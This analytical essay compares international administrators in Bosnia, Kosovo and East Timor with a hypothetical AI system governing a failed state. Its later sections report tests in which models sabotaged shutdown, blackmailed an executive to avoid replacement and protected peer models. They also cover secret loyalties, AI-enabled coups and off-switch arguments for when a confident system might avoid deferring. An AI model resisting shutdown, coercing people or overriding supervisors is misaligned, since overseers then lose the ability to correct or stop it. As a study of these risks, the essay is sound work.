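The two conditions are that Bosnia signs an agreement on closer ties with the EU, which it did in June 2008, and that the Steering Board judges the country to be complying fully with the Dayton agreement.

Ending an administration when conditions are met seems safer than ending it on a set date, because the administrator stays until the work is finished. But anyone who can block the work can also keep the administrator in place. Serb leaders want the office closed but reject a settlement that would give most public land to the central state. Denis Bećirović, the Bosniak chairman of Bosnia's presidency, asked the Security Council in 2026 to keep the office. A Bosniak leader who gave way on property would lose some of the land and the High Representative, whom many Bosniaks see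 as protection against secession. Even if neither side wants the conditions to go unmet, neither has much reason to make the concession that would meet them.

The last condition also leaves the decision with the principals. Even if Bosnia's politicians met every other condition, the Board would still have to agree that the situation was good enough. The Board can act without unanimity, as it did when it appointed Schmidt in 2021 over Russia's objections, but it has been unable to act when the United States and the large European countries disagreed.

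By May 2026 the United States, Britain and Russia also disagreed about closing the Office of the High Representative. *The situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (UN Transcripts, 2026), an automatic transcript of the Security Council's debate, records their positions. The American representative called the office temporary and wanted the next High Representative to hand its responsibilities to local leaders. The British representative said that the 5+2 conditions for closure were unmet and that the office still needed its executive powers. Russia demanded immediate closure. That autumn the office reported no progress on the 5+2 conditions.

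### How Schmidt lost his post

Christian Schmidt announced his resignation on 11 May 2026, after nearly five years as High Representative. A German newspaper report, summarised in European Western Balkans' *Christian Schmidt resigns as High Representative in BiH* (2026), said that the US government had been demanding his resignation for months and wanted a successor "who is easier to manage". The newspaper also reported that a US company linked to Donald Trump hoped to build a gas pipeline in Bosnia, and that Schmidt had raised concerns about it.

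Schmidt gave several explanations for leaving. At first he called the decision personal and, 24 Chasa reported, denied that anyone had forced him out. Later that month he said there had been "huge and unexpected" pressure from the United States. According to RTV Slon's *Schmidt priznao da je pritisak iz SAD-a imao ulogu u njegovoj ostavci*, he added that the pipeline had played some part but that he had never opposed it. Kosmo's *Schmidt geht* reported another interview, in which he said he could not do the job without agreement among the governments behind him and thought he could preserve that agreement only by leaving. These explanations are consistent if he could formally have stayed but expected little support.

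Milorad Dodik, the Bosnian Serb leader whom a court had banned from office for defying Schmidt, had tried to influence the decision through a lobbying campaign aimed mainly at the Trump administration. Schmidt said that Dodik had spent a lot of money on it, and one of Republika Srpska's lobbying contracts listed Schmidt's removal as a goal. This doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, since Washington had its own reasons. But when an administrator answers only to foreign governments, people who want to remove him have to lobby those governments, and few Bosnians could afford to.

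Removing Schmidt proved much easier than replacing him. At a meeting on 3 and 4 June, the United States and Italy backed Antonio Zanardi Landi, a retired Italian ambassador, while Britain, Germany, France and the EU backed the French diplomat René Troccaz. According to *Europe and US clash over name* (Spahic, 2026), the Americans wanted someone who would settle the property question so that the pipeline could go ahead, and the Europeans did not want to lose influence. After the meeting, Washington warned that it might scale back its role in Bosnia (Şimşek, 2026, *US warns it may rethink Bosnia role after deadlock on new envoy*).

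The dispute was about the office's powers as well as who should hold it. The Americans wanted the office to do less, while the Europeans supported its traditional executive authority, according to European Western Balkans' *The US will reconsider its role in the current international presence* (2026). Choosing a person would have largely decided the policy, so a compromise candidate was hard to find.

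On 30 June the Board again failed to choose a permanent successor to Schmidt. It appointed his American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from the next day and aimed to fill the post permanently by 14 July. OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026) shows that it also wanted Crishock to defend all his predecessors' decisions. On 14 July there was still no successor, and the Board only "noted without objection" that Crishock would continue until there was one, according to OHR's *Statement of the Chair of the PIC SBA* (2026). Oslobođenje's *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a* (2026) reported that he had all the powers of the office and that nobody knew when talks would resume.

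The stopgap had become open-ended within two weeks. It may also have reduced the pressure to compromise, because each side found it easier to accept than the other's candidate. Neither the United States nor the Europeans had got their own candidate, but an American diplomat would now run the office for as long as the Board stayed deadlocked, and the office kept the powers the Europeans wanted it to have.

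The Board's political directors, senior officials from the members' foreign ministries, met in Sarajevo on 1 and 2 December for the first time since June. Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reported that the office would not say beforehand whether the succession was on the agenda. Mondo observed that for months neither Bosnian nor foreign politicians had discussed a permanent appointment. The meeting ended without one, and Crishock said that the Board could choose a successor at any time.

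The Board could instead have given its stopgap only a caretaker's powers, such as the power to keep existing decisions in force but not to impose new laws or dismiss anyone. Continued deadlock would then have reduced the office's authority. The objection is that opponents would have tested a weak caretaker immediately. On the last day of the December meeting, Republika Srpska's assembly demanded that the foreign judges on Bosnia's Constitutional Court resign within 30 days, according to RTV Slon's *Crishock*. But Crishock had full powers at the time, and they did not prevent this challenge.

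A caretaker rule would be easier to enforce on an AI system than on a diplomat. If its principals missed a deadline for renewing its authority, the software could lose permission to issue new rules but still pay salaries under the old ones. This would avoid a sudden collapse and prevent the principals from keeping a full government running simply by failing to meet. It would be hard to decide what counts as routine, since an unpaid hospital supplier or a flood would soon require a decision that nobody had made before.

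### Who could switch off an AI system?

The host government would seem to be the natural party to recall an AI system, as it could cancel the contract and, if the computers were inside the country, send someone to unplug them. In a failed state, however, it may be unclear who the government is. In August 2024 one of Libya's rival authorities dismissed the governor of the central bank, which pays public salaries on both sides of the political divide. The governor refused to go and later fled abroad. The eastern authorities shut down most of the country's oil production in protest, and the crisis ended only after UN mediators helped the two sides agree on a new governor in September. If one faction tried to switch off an AI system that paid everyone, its rivals could respond in the same way.

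An outside power could cause an AI system to be withdrawn by putting pressure on its supplier. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off the refiner's email and other services, although Microsoft is American and India had not joined the sanctions. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. A government in a failed state could lose its AI system just as suddenly through a dispute between other countries, and it might not have a court that a supplier like Microsoft would take seriously.

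Cloud providers can also withdraw service from part of a state. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, after press reports that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data. A rich customer with skilled engineers can change suppliers before a withdrawal takes effect, so this kind of recall is weakest against the customers best able to misuse the system.

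Developers may withdraw a model for commercial reasons unrelated to how it is used. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, which makes a popular tool for writing software. SpaceX, which had just bought Cursor, makes the rival Grok models. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, and Cursor already offered its users models from other developers. A finance ministry that had used one model to run its budget for five years could not switch to another in eleven weeks without serious risk.

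These cases suggest that stopping an AI system would often be too easy. Ending the office in Bosnia takes agreement among several governments, whereas any one of several parties might be able to end an AI system's service. If a host government, an outside power, a developer and a cloud provider each had an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 34% in one year and 88% over five. The 10% figure is invented, but a country that depended on the system would want protection against withdrawal.

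A country could protect itself against arbitrary withdrawal by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on computers inside its borders. The developer then could not switch the model off remotely, even after discovering that it was dangerous. Using a second supplier creates a smaller version of the same problem, since principals who wanted to stop the AI administration would have to reach both suppliers. A country cannot make its AI system safe from arbitrary withdrawal without also making justified withdrawal harder, even if the system never resists shutdown.

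A supplier's withdrawal is also a poor substitute for recall because the supplier has no responsibility for what comes next. The UN kept a smaller mission in East Timor after independence, whereas a cloud company that cut off a government's AI system would not send advisers to help the finance ministry process nurses' pay manually.

### When taking the work back costs too much

Principals who can switch a system off, and agree that they should, may still decide that it isn't worth the cost. Suppose that taking its government back from an AI system would cost a country 40 million dollars at the start, mainly to hire and train people. The cost rises by 30% a year as officials leave, skills fade and more records depend on the software. Ending the system's rule is worth 100 million dollars to the principals, whenever they do it.

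| Years of AI rule | Cost of taking functions back (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 88 |
| 4 | 114 |
| 5 | 149 |

Recall is worthwhile after three years, when it costs 88 million, but not after four, when it costs 114 million. The cost passes 100 million after about three and a half years. The UN had governed Kosovo for five years before its first serious review of the territory's status.

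A deadlock among the principals can use up the remaining time, even if they all want to end the system's rule. Suppose they decide to remove the system after three years and two months, when taking the work back would cost about 92 million. If they then spend five months arguing about who should govern instead, as the Steering Board did over Schmidt's successor, the cost rises to about 102 million, and none of them has a financial reason to remove the system anymore.

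With these numbers, slowing the growth in the cost keeps recall worthwhile for longer than raising its value does. If recall were worth 200 million instead of 100 million, it would be worth its cost for about six years. If its value stayed at 100 million but the cost rose by only 10% a year, it would be worth its cost for nine and a half years. A principal could slow the growth by keeping local officials in practice and records in ordinary formats. The example leaves out the cost of doing this, which would start in the first year.

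It also assumes that the value of recall never changes. If a system became more harmful each year, the principals would have more and more reason to remove it, and that reason might grow faster than the difficulty of removing it. But they would have to know about the harm, and some of it might fall on people like the Roma families in Kosovo.

The comparison also depends on who pays. If donors had to pay the 88 million while most of the 100 million in benefits went to the population, they could reasonably conclude that recall was a bad use of their money. Voters who lived with the system's decisions might conclude the opposite, but under upward accountability they do not get to choose. Donors could partly solve this by paying the cost of recall into a separate fund at the start, before anyone knew whether recall would be necessary.

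### When the principal is the danger

This assumes that the principal wants what is good for the country, or at least wants the system to leave eventually. A small group that controlled the AI system might want to use it to stay in power. Recall would then offer no protection, because the people entitled to withdraw the system's authority would be the ones it was keeping in power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They mainly argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that some refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. If AI systems replaced enough soldiers and officials, a leader would depend on fewer people who might refuse.

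They identify three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appeared to serve the state while working for, say, an executive at the company that made it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI capabilities such as advanced hacking.

A failed state would struggle to detect an AI system's secret loyalty to someone, but a system that openly served the president may be the more immediate risk. A president who controlled the system's contract could use it to pay his own soldiers first, monitor his rivals' phones and delay every permit in districts that voted against him. He would still need armed men to put down a revolt, but he could manage without many of the clerks, tax officers and informers who might have disobeyed him or warned someone.

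Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, makes this worse. A system that does whatever its legitimate principal asks will also help that principal cancel an election, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training systems to refuse such requests, checking them for secret loyalties, and widening access to powerful systems so that no group has them to itself.

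Training a system to refuse to help with a coup is harder where there is no settled constitution. A system could recognise an order to arrest the whole parliament as part of a coup. It would be harder to judge a president's request to stop paying one of two factions that each claim to be the lawful parliament. If the system refused, it would keep paying a body that might have no right to the money, but obeying might end the last check on the president. Even a rule against removing elected leaders would have stopped Carlos Westendorp from dismissing the president of Republika Srpska in 1999, a decision he defended as protecting the peace.

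Another safeguard is to require two of three parties to renew the system's authority every few months. The three might be the host government, the country's parliament and a regional organisation such as the African Union. A president could not then keep the system running alone, and no single foreign government could shut it down. But the president may control parliament, and outsiders may prefer a dictator they can work with. The United States, France and Belgium knew how Mobutu Sese Seko governed Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but supported him for most of his 32 years in power because they valued him as an ally in the Cold War.

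## Did administrators want to leave, and would an AI system?

Most administrators had personal reasons to leave, and few stayed long. Their offices lasted mainly because foreign governments disagreed or thought the work was unfinished, and to a lesser extent because staff and organisations gained from renewal. An AI system would have no family to return to or career to advance, but it might still act to stay in power if it had not finished its task. In 2025 tests, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them, although researchers disagree about why.

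### How long the staff stayed

Six permanent heads ran UNMIK while it governed Kosovo, for an average of 18 months each. Bosnia's eight High Representatives up to June 2026 served an average of almost four years, although Valentin Inzko stayed for more than twelve. In East Timor, Sergio Vieira de Mello led the UN administration for all of its two and a half years.

Most of the administrations' international staff worked on short, renewable contracts, often for six months or a year. Many posts were empty. In August 2000, a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi reported that UN missions then six months to a year old had vacancies in about half of their posts in substantive fields and up to 40% of those in administration and logistics. East Timor's mission was in that age range, and Kosovo's was slightly older. The International Peace Institute (2017) found that the UN still had difficulty keeping people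 in hardship posts, despite repeated reforms.

Short stays waste a lot of knowledge. If a new tax adviser needs three months to learn the job, a six-month contract yields only three months of useful work, while a twelve-month contract yields nine. Local officials also have to explain the same things to each new arrival. The US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, SIGAR, wrote in 2021 that American agencies there had suffered "annual lobotomies" as staff left and their successors repeated old mistakes. Afghanistan had its own government, but foreign advisers in Kosovo and East Timor came and went at a similar pace.

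Rotation probably prolonged some missions, since an official who is still learning a job cannot hand it over, but it is hard to say by how much. East Timor's mission relied on short-term staff and still ended within three years, while the High Representatives' longer terms did not end Bosnia's administration.

Frequent departures had the advantage of making it hard for an administrator to build up personal power. No UN administrator seems to have tried to rule for life, but one who did would have needed loyal police commanders, judges and treasury officials, and most of the foreigners in those jobs would have gone home within a year or two.

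But rotation did not prevent theft. Jo Trutschler, a German who oversaw Kosovo's electricity company for the UN mission, diverted more than $4 million, and a German court sent him to prison in 2003. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to stay has a reason to look after the economy he taxes, while one who expects to leave has a reason to take what he can. A long stay does not necessarily lead to domination either. Inzko was the longest-serving High Representative, and he imposed nothing for almost seven years.

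### Why people wanted to go home

Kosovo and East Timor were difficult postings, especially at first, and many staff had left partners and children behind. Some postings were also dangerous. In August 2003 a truck bomb at the UN's headquarters in Baghdad killed 22 people, including Vieira de Mello, and the UN withdrew most of its international staff from Iraq within months.

The governments paying for these missions usually wanted to stop. Chesterman found that outside interest in a country fades quickly after a war, and that funding depends on how prominent the crisis is in donors' domestic politics. UNMIK has faced this pressure long after it stopped governing. In October 2025 the United States called the mission "bloated" and urged a drawdown, according to the United Nations. Britain wanted money to go where it achieved most, rather than to "legacy missions with outdated mandates" (UK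 government, *The UK calls on member states who have not yet done so*, 2025). By April 2026 the American representative was saying that the mission had reached "the end of the road" (Global Issues, *Kosovo mission head warns ‘mistrust’ threatens post-election stability*, 2026).

The norm of self-determination made it hard for administrators to defend staying. Junk (2006), in *Designing Multidimensional Peace Operations*, describes a dilemma between a people's right to govern itself and an outside authority that is almost sovereign but does not answer to that people. Administrators therefore said they would leave when the work was done.

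Christian Schmidt's resignation as High Representative in May 2026 shows that someone can want to leave and still oppose closing the office. He had hoped his term would end with the closure conditions met, according to Karadza's *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH* (2026). But he said Bosnia had not carried out key reforms, so the office's work remained essential. In June he said his departure would change nothing essential in that work, according to Oslobođenje's *Schmidt poručio* (2026).

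Two of his predecessors were less attached to the office. Carl Bildt said that it was no longer useful after 30 years and that Bosnia needed a new initiative, according to tportal's *Schmidt potvrdio ostavku, Dodik likuje*. *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* (Ferstl, 2026) reported that Wolfgang Petritsch, who had once dismissed 22 officials in a day, was among the critics who questioned whether the post should exist at all. Administrators may find it easier to call an office unnecessary once they no longer hold it. But Bildt and Petritsch were also judging a country that had been at peace for three decades, unlike the one they had governed.

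### Who gained from renewal

Foreign staff and the governments that contributed troops had a financial interest in renewing missions that most local people did not share. The job site UN Talent's *Chief of Mission Support* estimates that one senior post at UNMIK pays between $129,000 and $162,000, many times what most people in Kosovo earn. The Stimson Center's 2006 study of the economic effects of peacekeeping counted international salaries and payments to countries that supplied troops as money that ended up far from the mission area.

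The United States has suggested that this interest keeps UNMIK going. In October 2025 its representative said that 81% of the mission's budget paid for staff, who were doing work better suited to other agencies. He warned that a review of staffing should not simply justify the mission's existence, the Serbian newspaper Dnevnik reported.

The fall in UNMIK's size suggests that staff had limited power to protect their jobs. According to the United Nations, the mission's 2008–09 budget proposed keeping all 2,808 civilian posts even though Kosovo had declared independence, but assumed that more of them would be vacant. UNMIK now lists 356 civilian personnel, including 112 international staff. That is roughly 87% fewer people than there were posts, which somewhat exaggerates the fall because some posts were empty. In April 2026 the mission's head, Peter Due, said that a financial crisis had forced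 it to cut its filled posts by almost another 30% (United Nations' *Kosovo* (2026), an automatic transcript). Britain said that the budget would also fall by 8.6% (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements*).

The mission survived these cuts because it had support in the Security Council. Serbia's foreign minister called it indispensable in April 2026 and was still defending it that October, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN envoy warns of Kosovo tensions but welcomes end to deadlock*. Staff may have wanted their contracts renewed, but Serbia and its allies wanted a UN presence that treated Kosovo's status as unresolved. That second motive better explains why a mission with so few people and no governing power still exists.

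### What an AI system would have instead

An AI system would not earn a salary, feel homesick or fear a truck bomb. But the company supplying it would have a financial interest in renewing its contract, much as well-paid staff did. That company might also write the reports on whether the country could manage without the system. Whoever hired the company could reduce this conflict of interest by paying someone else to judge the country's readiness.

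Donors might put much less pressure on an AI system to leave, because it could cost much less than a UN mission. The UN spent $563 million on its East Timor mission in one year. An AI system that did the same work for a fiftieth of that would cost about $11 million, which few foreign ministries would fight to save. Low costs would help the country in most ways, but they would remove one of the main reasons outsiders have gone home.

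The norm of self-determination might carry over better to an AI system. AI models learn from human writing, including arguments against colonial rule, and developers can train them to respect a population's right to govern itself. A system trained this way might recommend a handover sooner than a nervous donor would. But it might also conclude, as Schmidt did, that the country had not yet met the conditions.

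### New versions with the same faults

AI models do not stay in service for long. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer API that July. An AI administration could therefore change models more often than Kosovo changed its head of mission.

A new model's judgements might not differ much from the old one's, however, because the same company may train it on much of the same data with similar methods. Faults can also pass from one model to another in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues trained a model to favour owls and used it to generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, built from the same base, on those numbers. The second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the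 two models came from different bases, which is a good reason to choose a successor from another supplier.

A principal would also have to decide whether a new AI system could read its predecessor's notes. Access to them would solve the problem that SIGAR described, but the new system would also inherit the predecessor's mistakes, such as a false record that a particular mayor was corrupt. If the principal erased the notes at each change of model, the new system would know as little as a diplomat on his first day. UN missions faced the same conflict between keeping knowledge and preventing entrenchment, and they didn't resolve it either.

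The same model could also hold every office at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems built on humans are less likely to have correlated failures, meaning failures that happen together. It cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' paid use of large language models in their own software. A fault at one of these companies could therefore affect many organisations at once.

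Suppose a country has ten ministries, and each has a 5% chance of making a disastrous error in a given year. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one ministry will make one, but almost no chance that all ten will. If one model runs all ten and they fail only together, the chance of any disaster falls to 5%, but a disaster would affect the entire government. The expected number of failed ministries is the same in both cases. But a country can usually survive one failed ministry with help from the others, so having one model run all ten is more dangerous.

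Human administrators were not fully independent of each other. UN planners reused Kosovo's design in East Timor, along with the idea that the territory was an empty shell. Different AI models might also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An AI auditor from a second company might therefore miss many of an AI finance ministry's mistakes.

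### Why many goals might lead a system to avoid shutdown

An AI system might resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system can usually do more towards its goal while it is running, so if it can foresee being switched off and can prevent it, preventing it will often help with the goal. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it has been switched off. The same holds if the goal is curing malaria or collecting customs duties.

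Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose a system can bring about any one of ten final outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If its goal ranks the outcomes at random, being switched off will come top only one time in ten. The other nine times, the system does best by staying on, at least until it has reached the outcome it prefers. With 100 possible outcomes, staying on would be better for 99% of goals.

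Critics object that developers do not choose goals at random, but train systems to be useful to people, who tend to want systems that stop when told to. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such results fall well short of showing that real AI systems will seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that keep more options open later, but he thought this gave only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Turner has also cautioned against treating a theorem about optimal behaviour as a forecast of what trained systems will do.

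The critics are right that the theorem does not establish how likely resistance is. But the argument about unfinished work does not assume that goals are random, and a mandate to govern a failed state would include many tasks that are never finished. For example, one condition for closing the High Representative's office is that the rule of law is firmly established. An AI system trained to pursue that goal could always find another court to improve, and switching it off would prevent that. Schmidt's reason for keeping his office open was similar, even though he was leaving.

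A principal could give the system limited tasks instead, such as running the payroll until 31 December. The system would not need to keep running in January to complete that task. But the country would still need a payroll in January, so someone would have to decide whether to renew the task, and the system's advice could influence that decision.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a reason for an AI system to accept being switched off. Their system is uncertain about what a human wants. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to stop it. If the human understands the choice and decides rationally, the decision gives the system useful information, so the system does at least as well by leaving the off switch alone as by disabling it.

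Suppose an AI administrator is considering closing a loss-making port. It thinks the closure has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the population and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A supervisor who is always right would allow the closure if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

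Real supervisors make mistakes. If *e* is the chance that the supervisor decides wrongly in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*.

| Supervisor's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |

The two options are equally good when the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, which is also the chance that the system itself is wrong about the port. These two figures match whenever a good closure gains as much as a bad one loses. If the system were 95% sure that closing the port was right, deferring would be better only if the supervisor erred less than 5% of the time. A system that becomes more confident in its own judgement therefore has less reason to defer, even if its supervisor is as competent as before.

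The bottom row of the table describes an administrator who is convinced that local people always choose wrongly. He values letting them decide at −4 and deciding for them at 2, so he overrules them because he is trying to help. Few administrators were that extreme, but Petritsch and Ashdown both defended overriding elected politicians they considered obstructive.

The calculation depends on the administrator's estimate of the error rate, and that estimate can be badly wrong. If local people want to keep the port open because it employs their families, an outsider may count this difference in values as a mistake. People may also value making the decision themselves. If that is worth 3 points in the example, deferring is worth 9 − 10*e* and remains the better choice until the supervisor is wrong 70% of the time. A designer could train a system to include this value, though nobody knows how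 large it should be.

If local officials in a failed state lost their skills while an AI system did their work, they would make mistakes more often. The system would have accurate evidence of this, and so less reason over time to defer to them. The country would then need training or rules that made the system defer even when it expected its supervisors to be wrong.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) later showed that a system with information its supervisor lacks may do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the supervisor is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. An AI system running a treasury would know much that the president did not. It could explain some of this, but the president could not easily check the explanation.

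The governments overseeing Bosnia have set a rule for when their administrator may use executive powers, rather than relying on his judgement. When they appointed Louis Crishock as acting High Representative in June 2026, they agreed that he could use these powers only if existing decisions or the Dayton agreement were under threat, and only with their explicit political support. Adi Ćerimagić, an analyst at the European Stability Initiative, described these limits in *Ćerimagić* (2026), published by European Western Balkans. Crishock has all the office's legal powers, but on this account he is not supposed to decide alone when to use them.

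### What the shutdown tests found

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, carried out the most direct tests. It gave AI models simple mathematics problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. In its first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it. The number fell to 7 when the researchers added that instruction.

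Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Under certain conditions, some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed not to. Others rarely or never did. Small changes in wording had large effects, and models were less likely to obey the instruction when it came from the system's operator than when it was in the user's message. That is worrying for a government, because it would normally set the system's limits as the operator.

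Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought that confusion about the instructions explained the early results better than a desire to survive. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, and those the researchers tested stopped interfering when told clearly that shutdown took priority. This explanation fits o3's behaviour well, but it is less reassuring for an AI administrator. A mandate to keep hospitals open and also to accept replacement contains the same kind of conflict, and its drafters may not notice every case where the two instructions clash.

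In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how AI models respond to the threat of replacement rather than shutdown. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that the company's goals now conflicted with its own. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models also used blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals.

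The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates do not predict how often a deployed system would behave this way. The models may also have treated the situation as fiction. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This may mean that the model was more dangerous when it thought the situation was real, but a model's stated beliefs are not always a reliable guide to its behaviour.

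Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a wider criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI systems with studies in the 1970s that claimed apes had learned human language. They argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to describe behaviour in human terms. The objection about anecdotes does not apply to Palisade's main finding, which rests on a large number of runs, but the cause of the behaviour is still uncertain.

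*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reported that, in tests, several models sometimes acted to prevent another model's shutdown without being asked. If this happens outside the laboratory, a government should not rely on one AI system to help retire another. The problem would be more serious if the same model held every office.

### Training systems to accept shutdown

Developers now train their models to accept shutdown. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or stop them. They may object openly, as an official may protest against a decision and still carry it out.

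Some evidence suggests that training helps. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a blackmail rate of zero in its test, compared with 96% earlier. It also found that training worked better when it explained the reasons for good behaviour than when it only showed examples. But Anthropic was assessing its own models on a test that had been public for months, and newer models often recognise when they are being tested.

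The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training systems to have no preference about how long they run. Such a system would try to do well for as long as it ran, but would not give up anything to run longer. Early experiments with small, simple systems have had some success. A government would need a system that had this indifference and also made five-year plans for roads and schools, which is much harder to train.

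Anthropic has also tried to make retirement less final. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the files of every publicly released Claude model for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them, partly because some models had behaved badly in tests when facing replacement. A human administrator could go home after leaving office and take another job, and preservation may be the nearest equivalent for an AI model. It would not help with a system that objected to leaving work unfinished, such as running a hospital, because a stored model cannot continue that work.

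Most published tests also last for minutes or hours, while an AI administrator might govern for years and accumulate plans and records. A principal could get better evidence by having local staff or another supplier's model replace the system in one district for a month each year. If the system withheld records or gave its replacement misleading advice, the principal would learn this while only one district was affected. A system might behave well in every trial because it could expect to get the district back after a month, yet still resist permanent removal. The principal could make the trials more realistic by sometimes leaving the replacement in place.
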